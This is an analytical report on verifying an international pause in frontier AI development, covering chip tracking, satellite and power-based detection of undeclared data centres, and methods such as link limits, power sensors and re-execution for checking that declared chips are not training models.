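The easiest activity to detect may not be the one most worth stopping. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) would intervene only in development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The main danger it identifies is the automation of AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of improving AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace this work through international coordination. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the deal in Plan A as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Automated research consists largely of inference and work on algorithms, the bottom two rows of the table. Ranking activities by danger could therefore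 nearly reverse the table's order.

The usual reply is that a limit on chip making would also slow the research that monitors cannot see, because automated research needs chips too. Harack and colleagues argue that chips, as physical objects, are easier to control than data or algorithms, and that nobody can develop or run AI without computing hardware. Such a limit would help, but even a complete halt to production would stop only the growth of the chip stock. How much a halt helps depends on how much research the existing chips can support, and better algorithms would raise that amount during the halt.

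The problem gets worse when a suspension displaces work into other activities. A developer barred from pre-training still has its chips, staff and money, and will probably use them for whatever remains legal. One option is inference-time scaling, which is why Daley regards a limit on training compute as governing a warning sign and not capability itself. The ban still has some effect, because the developer presumably had a reason to prefer pre-training and now gets less for its money. But if the next best option is nearly as good, the suspension delays progress only slightly, and the work has moved to where monitors see less.

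The parties can reduce displacement by restricting the substitutes at the same time, even crudely. One way is MIRI's rule that if nobody can establish what chips are being used for, their owner loses them until someone finds a way to check. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the owner rather than the inspector. Governments whose economies depend on AI would find this hard to accept.

If the suspension covers training but not chip making, each side can keep stockpiling chips while it lasts and train a much larger model when it ends, or break out sooner. This kind of growth shortens the violator's catch-up time in Gan's scenario.

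A proposal from October 2026 tries to prevent this by changing the chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write the proposal, describe a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which cannot do some of the operations that training needs. As the new chips became plentiful, Mint reports, states would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

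This is the best answer to stockpiling, and it also starts with the activity that is easiest to detect. It is weakest in the early years, when all the old chips still exist and their replacements are scarce. Buyers would also have a strong incentive to stock up between the first serious talks and the day production stops. The authors reply that going well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing ordinary inference. This is more reassuring about finding the chips than about establishing what they are used for, because ordinary inference is a good cover story. More efficient training would also reduce the number of chips a violator needed.

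The hardwired pause does less to limit automated research. Holliday says manufacturers could design the new chips to run only approved models. An approved model could still design better algorithms, and the pause would keep increasing the number of chips available to run it. Anyone who thinks automated research is the main danger would need another restriction alongside the pause.

### When to start with something harder to detect

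A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $h$ be the harm an activity would do if nobody restrained it, $q$ the share of that harm a ban would prevent, $s$ the harm from work that moves to something still legal, and $c$ the loss to a state that keeps the ban while its rival breaks it. The value of the ban to that state is roughly

$$V = qh - s - (1-q)c$$

Suppose that a ban on large pre-training has $h = 10$, $q = 0.8$ and $s = 5$, and a ban on automated research has $h = 20$, $q = 0.3$ and $s = 1$. If being cheated does little damage, say $c = 2$, pre-training scores 2.6 and automated research 3.6, so the activity that is harder to detect should come first. Restricting the substitutes for pre-training as well, so that $s$ falls from 5 to 1, would raise its score to 6.6 and reverse the order. If being cheated is very damaging, with $c = 10$ and the other values as they were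 at first, pre-training scores 1 and automated research minus 2. A state would then be better off with no ban on automated research than with one that its rival could easily break. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones with any precision. But the examples show that the case for starting with detectable activities depends mainly on how damaging it is to be cheated, while the case against depends on how dangerous the less detectable activities are and how much banned work would shift to substitutes.

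Giving inspectors extensive access can also change the ranking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's laboratories, and argues that this could verify limits on development now, without years spent developing new technology. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors inside a laboratory could question researchers and see their work, so automated research there might be easier to detect than a pre-training run at an undeclared site. But the governments would have to accept the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe expect them to refuse. They might accept it if they were frightened enough of what AI could do, and the ranking would then depend more on politics than on physical traces.

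In an emergency there may be no time to arrange that access. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* (2026) describes a scenario in which the US government has two to four weeks to reach an initial deal with China, which would allow about three months to negotiate a better one. The initial deal would rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export data, and might impose strict requirements on data centres above a certain size. For such a short period, starting with the most detectable activity is clearly the better choice, because three months leave little time to stockpile chips or reorganise research around what is still legal. Over several years both become likely, and a suspension that still covered only the activities at the top of the table would be much weaker than it looked.

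Vaynman and Volpe suggest another option for technologies in the dead zone, which is to restrict their use instead of their possession. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took a similar approach, banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a weapon with limited effects, but it suits AI training badly if the fear is that one model could do irreversible harm. In that case, even an unreliable ban on the activity that produces such a model may be worth having early.

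## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

Monitors can enforce a ban on large training runs only on the chips they know about. They can track new chips from the factory or search for the buildings that already hold chips. Tracking new chips should work well, because a few companies make nearly all of them. But nobody tracked the millions of chips already sold, and the methods for finding those work much better on large sites than on small ones.

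### From the factory to the data centre

At most steps in making an AI chip, there are very few suppliers to choose from. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the world's advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC also dominates the step that joins processor and memory in a single package, with no alternative of comparable scale.

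They describe a tracking scheme that depends on this concentration. Monitors would record each new AI chip when the factory makes it, then follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored data centre. By default, the agreement would prohibit transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the scheme. If monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop production. Monitors could also check one company's records against another's. For example, a given chip design uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so a packaging plant that bought memory for 100,000 chips and reported 90,000 would have to account for the other 10,000.

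Thieves or smugglers could still divert chips in transit, and they would need to divert fewer as the training limit fell. A state might also build a secret chip plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today because the plants are so large and complex. Building one would become easier if older, simpler chips were enough for a violation. But they expect hidden data centres to be the more serious problem by then, since those are smaller than any chip plant.

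Chips could report their own location, which would spare inspectors many visits. But Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner could falsify the reports by tampering with the chip or feeding it a false GPS signal, and that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this. Inspectors would therefore still have to count chips in person.

The accounts would have to balance in roughly this way:

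$$U = S + P - R - D$$

Here $U$ is the unaccounted-for computing capacity, $S$ the stock when tracking begins, $P$ what factories have produced since, $R$ what monitors have seen destroyed, and $D$ what inspectors have counted at declared sites. Good tracking gives accurate values for $P$, $R$ and $D$ but does not improve the estimate of $S$, and any error in $S$ produces an equal error in $U$.

### The chips already sold

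The research institute Epoch AI estimates the existing stock of AI chips in *AI Chip Sales*, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together these chips account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. The makers seldom disclose how many they sell, so Epoch infers the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, Epoch divides each quarter's revenue among the chip models, then uses estimated prices to work out how many chips the company shipped, as the *Methodology* for the sales count explains. The total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

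Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) cite a later Epoch total of 20.2 million chips, but this number is probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's compute at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million (78 per cent) to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

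The traced share is so high because a few companies own most of the stock. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The tracing relies on financial data and estimates, not a list of serial numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership count, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then adjusts the shares slightly to fit what each company says it spends on equipment. This method is reasonable for studying an industry, but it would give an inspector only a starting point.

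The remainder of about a million is also uncertain. For most of Epoch's sales figures, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. Errors for individual chip models partly cancel in the total, but an error of only 5 per cent in the total would be a million H100-equivalents, as much as the remainder itself.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists further gaps in its data. Its Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Nvidia often delivers to companies that assemble servers, so months may pass before the chips reach a data centre. The count also shows who owns the chips, not where they are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own little of the computing they rely on, and American companies often build data centres abroad. These gaps would affect the two sides of an agreement between the United States and China unequally. A Chinese analyst can learn a lot about American chips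 from five companies' earnings reports, while an American analyst has one figure for all of China, which omits chips that have already been deliberately hidden.

Epoch thinks an AI chip typically lasts between three and six years, so a hidden stock would shrink if its owner could not replace failed chips, although careful use might make them last longer. The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of it. If growth continued at that pace, a register of new chips opened two years before a suspension would cover most of the world's capacity when the suspension began. Governments could open one without agreeing to suspend anything, and it may be the most useful step available before a treaty.

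### The sites on the map

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. That figure was already old when they published it, since 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as giving it for November 2025. Epoch's *Methodology* for its data-centre catalogue estimates that the catalogue covered 46 per cent of deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

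The catalogue has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in early August 2026, and its *Data Centers* has 96, with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The largest site by power is an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts (MW), and the largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

Epoch, a small organisation, tripled its coverage in about a year using public documents and commercial satellite images, and a government could presumably do much better. But Epoch was looking for data centres that their owners mostly announce. It usually learns of a site from a company statement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database, and only then looks for it in satellite images. For example, *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County,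 Mississippi, which made the site much easier to find. Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States, where local governments often put building and air-quality permits online. Epoch says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing. Satellites are supposed to reliably find sites as small as 10 MW, so any omissions between 10 and 100 MW probably reflect how much effort Epoch has spent more than what satellites can see.

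### What satellites can see

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building. Epoch's analysts look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Scher and Thiergart add that infrared images may show whether a data centre is in use, because its temperature stays within a narrow range day and night. A state can look for all these signs without the other side's consent.

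Telling one kind of data centre from another is much harder. Scher and Thiergart think analysts are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from others in satellite images, and may struggle even to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Any large server hall run by a bank, phone company or web host could therefore cause a false alarm.

The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of size:

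$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \times c}{k}$$

Here $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power available to the computers, $n$ is the number of cooling units, $c$ is the heat each unit can remove, and $k$ is an allowance for heat from other equipment. Epoch estimates $c$ from features such as the number and width of a unit's fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time.

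That accuracy is good enough to catch an owner who declares half a site's real capacity, but not to reveal a small secret cluster inside a large declared site. An extra 10 MW at Colossus 2, which has a capacity of 946 MW, would add about 1 per cent. Baker pointed out in 2023 that a state might hide chips at a declared data centre, in a secret room or in an area that supposedly contains none. To find them, inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans, which the IAEA calls design information verification. Baker and colleagues would use the same check on AI data centres.

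### Clymer's classifier and the 10 MW line

Searching a whole country by eye would take too long, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (Buskirk, 2016) trained software to pick out data centres from Landsat images. A classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 produced the result that matters most for AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

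They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below this size. They don't give the number of sites in the sample or the false-alarm rate. If the sample had 30 sites above 10 MW, for example, a classifier that misses one in ten such sites could still have found all 30 by chance. The false-alarm rate is needed to judge how useful the classifier would be in a real search, because a classifier could find every large data centre simply by flagging every building.

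The 10 MW threshold is also less certain than it sounds. No site in the sample fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point where detection fails could be anywhere in that range. The four misses among smaller sites are weak evidence, since a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. There is also a known exception above 10 MW. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which probably puts them well over 10 MW. Epoch's researchers recognise these buildings because they know what Amazon builds.

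Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure is a sensible planning assumption, but nobody has measured the real limit.

There is a physical reason to expect the signal to fade somewhere in this range, though, because smaller sites can use more ordinary cooling.

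| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | What else looks similar | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Ordinary data centres, some factories, large hospitals | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
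| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column are based on an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. The estimate has no figure for 1 MW, so the middle row shows only upper and lower limits. Pilz and Heim think their count of the largest sites is probably too low, because it misses many company-owned and Chinese data centres.

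The computers in a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, but their cooling towers look out of place because such towers normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on a supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

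Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures at an angle, which helps with doubtful cases. They can still photograph only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

The physical limit on detection depends on heat, so its value in H100-equivalents will rise as chips become more efficient. By Epoch's figures, New Carlisle has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. A 10 MW site with current chips could therefore hold about 8,000 to 12,000. An agreement that treated 10,000 H100-equivalents as a permanent detection limit would gradually become too optimistic.

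### Electricity records

A data centre draws a large and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night, so it shows up clearly in a utility's records. A 10 MW site is big enough for the utility to notice it as a customer.

Like data centres, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines run around the clock. American energy officials identified 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. At 1 MW, a data centre's load also resembles those of hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 0.1 MW load is typical of a mid-sized commercial customer, of which the United States alone has millions.

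Electricity records are harder to obtain than satellite images because utilities hold them. A government can order its own utilities to hand them over, but not a rival's, so the records are much more useful for finding illegal sites on its own territory than for investigating another government. They also miss sites with their own power plants. More and more legitimate data centres generate their own electricity, so an off-grid site may come to seem less suspicious.

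The records are also a poor guide to a site's size. Epoch finds that data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because equipment stands idle or needs maintenance, so a site's consumption usually understates its capacity.

### People and purchases

Informants can report what a building is for, which satellites cannot see. Its technicians may know whether it holds AI chips, who uses the chips, and whether staff have been told to keep quiet about them. A foreign intelligence service can recruit such people without the host state's consent. An official whistleblower scheme needs a government willing to protect informants, which is least likely where the government runs the secret site.

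Informants raise false alarms for different reasons. An employee may misunderstand a project, a competitor may want to cause trouble, and a government may plant a false report to waste the inspectors' time. A tip is most useful when it identifies a place that inspectors can check by other methods.

Builders and suppliers also leave records. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and suggest that suppliers could disclose to monitors what they sell and to whom. In 2023, Baker had proposed monitoring purchases of this equipment. A small company that orders large chillers, several generators and a substation may well be building a data centre. But the same purchases would be unremarkable for a hospital group, and much of the equipment for data centres below 1 MW comes from ordinary catalogues.

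A smaller data centre also leaves fewer of these traces, because it has fewer staff and contractors, attracts less local attention, and may need fewer permits. But some remain even at sites without cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents may look exactly like a supermarket from above, yet a single electrician who worked there could reveal it. Human sources are probably monitors' best chance of finding small sites, though nobody has published a detection rate for such sources.

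### How many innocent buildings a search would flag

To see what these limits mean for an inspectorate, suppose that a state has hidden five sites and that monitors screen all plausible buildings of the same size, using satellite images and whatever records they have. Suppose they wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other buildings. That rate is optimistic because satellites alone would flag nearly every ordinary data centre, so it assumes that analysts have already cleared most of them through permits and company documents.

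| Size in H100-equivalents | Innocent buildings screened (assumed) | Chance of flagging a hidden site (assumed) | Innocent buildings flagged | Hidden sites flagged, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 95 per cent | 50 | 4.75 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 50 per cent | 750 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 5 per cent | 50,000 | 0.25 |

The first two building counts fall within the ranges for data centres worldwide. The third is a guess, and a low one given the millions of similar customers in the United States. The last detection rate equals the false-alarm rate because screening is no better than picking buildings at random if a hidden site looks just like its neighbours.

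If inspectors could visit 200 sites a year, they would need about three months to check every alarm in the top row. That is manageable, although a training run might finish in that time. Checking the alarms in the middle row would take almost four years, and those in the bottom row 250 years. More sensitive screening would only produce more alarms to check.

They can demand two kinds of evidence before they send anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, so a site that escapes one may show up in the other. If both methods had the error rates in the middle row and their errors were unrelated, only about 38 innocent buildings would trigger both alarms instead of 750, but only a quarter of the hidden sites would trigger both. In practice the errors are probably related. A cold store, for example, has large chillers on the roof and draws steady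 power all night, so it would trigger both alarms for the same reason. A customs record or a tip from an employee would add more, because neither depends much on cooling.

### When the owner is hiding the site

Everything so far assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. Ordinary data centres are conspicuous because their owners have no reason to spend money on hiding them. A government that expected a search could make its site look like another kind of building, keep it off the public grid, or put it underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think that active concealment makes it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect sites at the upper end to be difficult to hide. Even the lower end is worrying, because in under four months 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could match the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

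Technical intelligence offers limited help in finding undeclared data centres. Training produces distinctive traffic between chips, but it stays on the data centre's internal network, and the traffic that leaves the building is light and easy to disguise. Sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even from underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country. Scher and Thiergart also mention existing methods for detecting underground construction, which would at least raise the risk of being caught while digging.

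Chip accounting limits how many chips a state could be hiding. If about a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, no secret cluster can be much larger than that. This is a weak limit, because a million is nearly the size of Colossus 2. But a secret Colossus 2 would need almost a gigawatt of power and matching cooling, and satellites would be very unlikely to miss it. A state could more plausibly hide the same chips in a hundred buildings of 10,000 each, and what it could train would then depend largely on whether the sites could work together.

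Each act of concealment also creates new evidence. Unusual construction needs engineers, a private power supply needs equipment and fuel, and everyone involved has to keep the secret for as long as the site exists. No public study has measured whether this added risk of exposure outweighs what the owner gains by hiding, though intelligence agencies may know more.

### MIRI's plan for the existing stock

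MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most ambitious plan for finding existing chips. Intelligence agencies and domestic police forces from the member states would search for chips together. Owners would have to report their chips, and investigators would compare these reports with supply-chain records, electricity use, open sources, whistleblowers' accounts and challenge inspections. The coalition would then gather the chips into monitored facilities. The United States and China would also keep their own means of checking, since neither is likely to trust a joint body completely.

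According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, monitoring under the draft would start at clusters equivalent to 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would fit in a cupboard and is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find. Remote searches will not find many of these clusters, so the plan depends on owners obeying the law and on using sales records to find those who do not.

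For private owners this may work fairly well. Most companies would report their chips if the penalties were serious, and a government can demand invoices, search buildings and question staff on its own territory, which no foreign monitor can do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if the tracking of new chips works, monitors have to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins, because no more chips can reach undeclared sites afterwards.

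If a site belongs to the government, that government's own police will not be looking for it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check that the other had enforced the rules at home. The rival government would have to rely on its satellites, its informants and its right to demand an inspection, and informants may be its only means of finding a site of a few thousand chips.

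## Checking that declared data centres are not training

Once an owner has declared a data centre, monitors know where it is and roughly how many chips it holds, but they still have to find out what the chips are doing. The simplest checks require little expertise beyond an electrician's, but they allow the owner almost no use of the chips. If an agreement permits more useful work, monitors have to inspect the computation more directly.

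| Method | What monitors measure | What a good result proves | How it fails | What it reveals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off | Electricity reaching the site | Almost nothing is running | A second supply or a generator | Almost nothing | Usable now |
| Inspectors and cameras | Number and position of chips | The chips are still there | Training and inference look the same | Layout, equipment and staff | Usable now |
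| Limits on links | Data capacity between groups of chips | The groups cannot train a large model together | Hidden cables, or training that needs less communication | Network layout | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Power sensors | Current or power over time | The pattern fits the declared work | Disguised training, or unfamiliar honest work | Timing and type of work, possibly model design | Prototypes on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
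| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The traffic fits the declared work | Flaws in the tap or the analysis | Potentially models and data | Proposal |
| Re-execution | Results of repeated samples of work | The declared work really ran | Forged records, or work nobody declared | Code, data and models, unless a neutral computer does the checking | Proposal |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | The chip's own signed records | What the chip ran | Hacked chips or untrustworthy makers | Depends on the design | Some security features exist, secure metering does not |

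### Switching chips off and watching them

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off by measuring the electricity that reaches it. They also have to disconnect generators and batteries, look for a second supply and seal the switches. This check produces few errors, because chips cannot compute without power. But an idle building still needs power for lighting and alarms. If inspectors allowed 100 kW for these, that would be enough to run about 100 H100-equivalents, at roughly 1 kW each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, rates coarse power monitoring of whole sites as usable today.

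If declared data centres may keep their chips running, inspectors can still check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave the building. The cameras would help keep the count accurate, since chips could not be moved to an undeclared cluster unseen. But they would not reveal forbidden training inside the data centre, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing.

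### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement can make large training runs impractical at a site that still serves customers by limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips. In a large run, these groups repeatedly exchange corrections for every parameter in the model, whereas chips answering questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough for the text but too slow for the corrections.

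With a limit of one megabyte a second, each group could send about 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. One full set of corrections for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, comes to 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it would take more than nine days, and a large run needs thousands of such exchanges. Even if the owner compressed the corrections a hundredfold, each exchange would take over two hours. A group of 128 H100s working alone at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a year, roughly a twenty-fourth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

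Inspectors can check the limit by examining cables and switches, without seeing any code. They might miss a hidden cable, and the limit would hamper permitted work whose output is much larger than text, such as generating video. A group of 128 chips could still do a good deal of post-training, and training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit further. But Scher and Thiergart think the limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, so it is probably the most useful check that parties could have soon.

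### Recognising training by its power draw

If the chips keep their fast links, monitors have to recognise training while it is happening. Inference only produces output, whereas each training step also calculates corrections to the parameters and applies them. The chip spends most of this update moving data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

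Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. They trained the software on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected three disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the other, "diluted LoRA", only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and the operator dilutes it by mixing in decoy inference. Adding a rule that flags the dip in power raised detection to at least 98 per cent. They wrote that rule after seeing which disguise had evaded detection, so the 48 to 88 per cent range is a better guide to how the software would perform against a new disguise.

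Chips also report their power use, temperature and memory activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of methods for disguising training. The software averaged 92.2 per cent accuracy against families that were new to it, but caught only about 43 per cent of the hardest.

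These results depend on counters that the operator cannot alter, which current chips do not guarantee. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. The results are still progress, since as late as April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, presents software that learns only what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so monitors do not have to anticipate every disguise. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden in ordinary inference on the test day, usually within about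 three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would still be too many for a large site, because monitoring 10,000 chips separately would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips is also uncertain, because the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of the declared work on the test day and was idle for the rest. Kimpson used one small model and did not test diluted LoRA as a disguise. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless calculation.

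The operator can also tamper with the recordings from which the monitor learns what is normal. If the recordings leave out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms whenever that work runs, and inspectors will notice. Secret training during the recordings is more dangerous. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

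### Metering a whole site

Monitors could meter the power of the whole building instead of fitting a probe to every chip. In a typical large training run, the chips compute and then pause in unison to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) track this rhythm as its speed changes, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In their tests, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

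One site provides 288 five-minute readings a day, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day. When the method combined a full day's readings, it had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise. That disguise varied the amount of work in each step to blur the rhythm, and it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings. In small-scale training it also raised the computation needed by 93 to 267 per cent, so an operator would need roughly two to four times as many chips or as much time.

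The study simulated all its power data and had to build its own model of how inference uses power. The false-alarm rate depends on how realistic that model is. Other equipment with a similar power cycle would also trigger the alarm. The method is cheap and reveals little sensitive information, so a test at a real data centre would be very valuable.

Network taps would provide more direct evidence. A tap records the data that chips exchange, which monitors can compare with the declared work. This data could also expose the model itself, so most designs would encrypt the data or keep only a code that identifies it. Baker and colleagues say that both the taps and the software to analyse their recordings still need to be developed.

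### Shavit's scheme and re-execution

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of re-executing parts of a declared run. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model.

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory, so inspectors know which chips each owner has.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip, or a trusted server, keeps a hash, which is a short code that matches only that copy. Because the owner cannot predict the moment, it cannot swap in an innocent model beforehand.
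3. The owner keeps a "training transcript" of each run, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner supplies a transcript of the run that produced it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors repeat only parts and check that the results match.
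6. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can calculate the size of the run and compare it with the training limit.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends on how much of the owner's stock took part in the run. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula reduces to

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips to examine in a year, $p$ is the desired chance of catching the run, and $q$ is the share of the owner's chips that hold a hash from the run. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s uses about 4,030 of them for a year to train a model with $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and inspectors sample every 30 days, $q$ is about 0.038. Inspectors would need to examine 60 chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a run the size of GPT-3, which used about 1/400 as much computation, they would need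 to examine more than 24,000.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor for runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. That equals 30 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents Epoch counted in 2026. But the estimate is for catching a run within 30 days after it ends. To catch one earlier, inspectors would have to look for smaller amounts of forbidden training and examine more chips.

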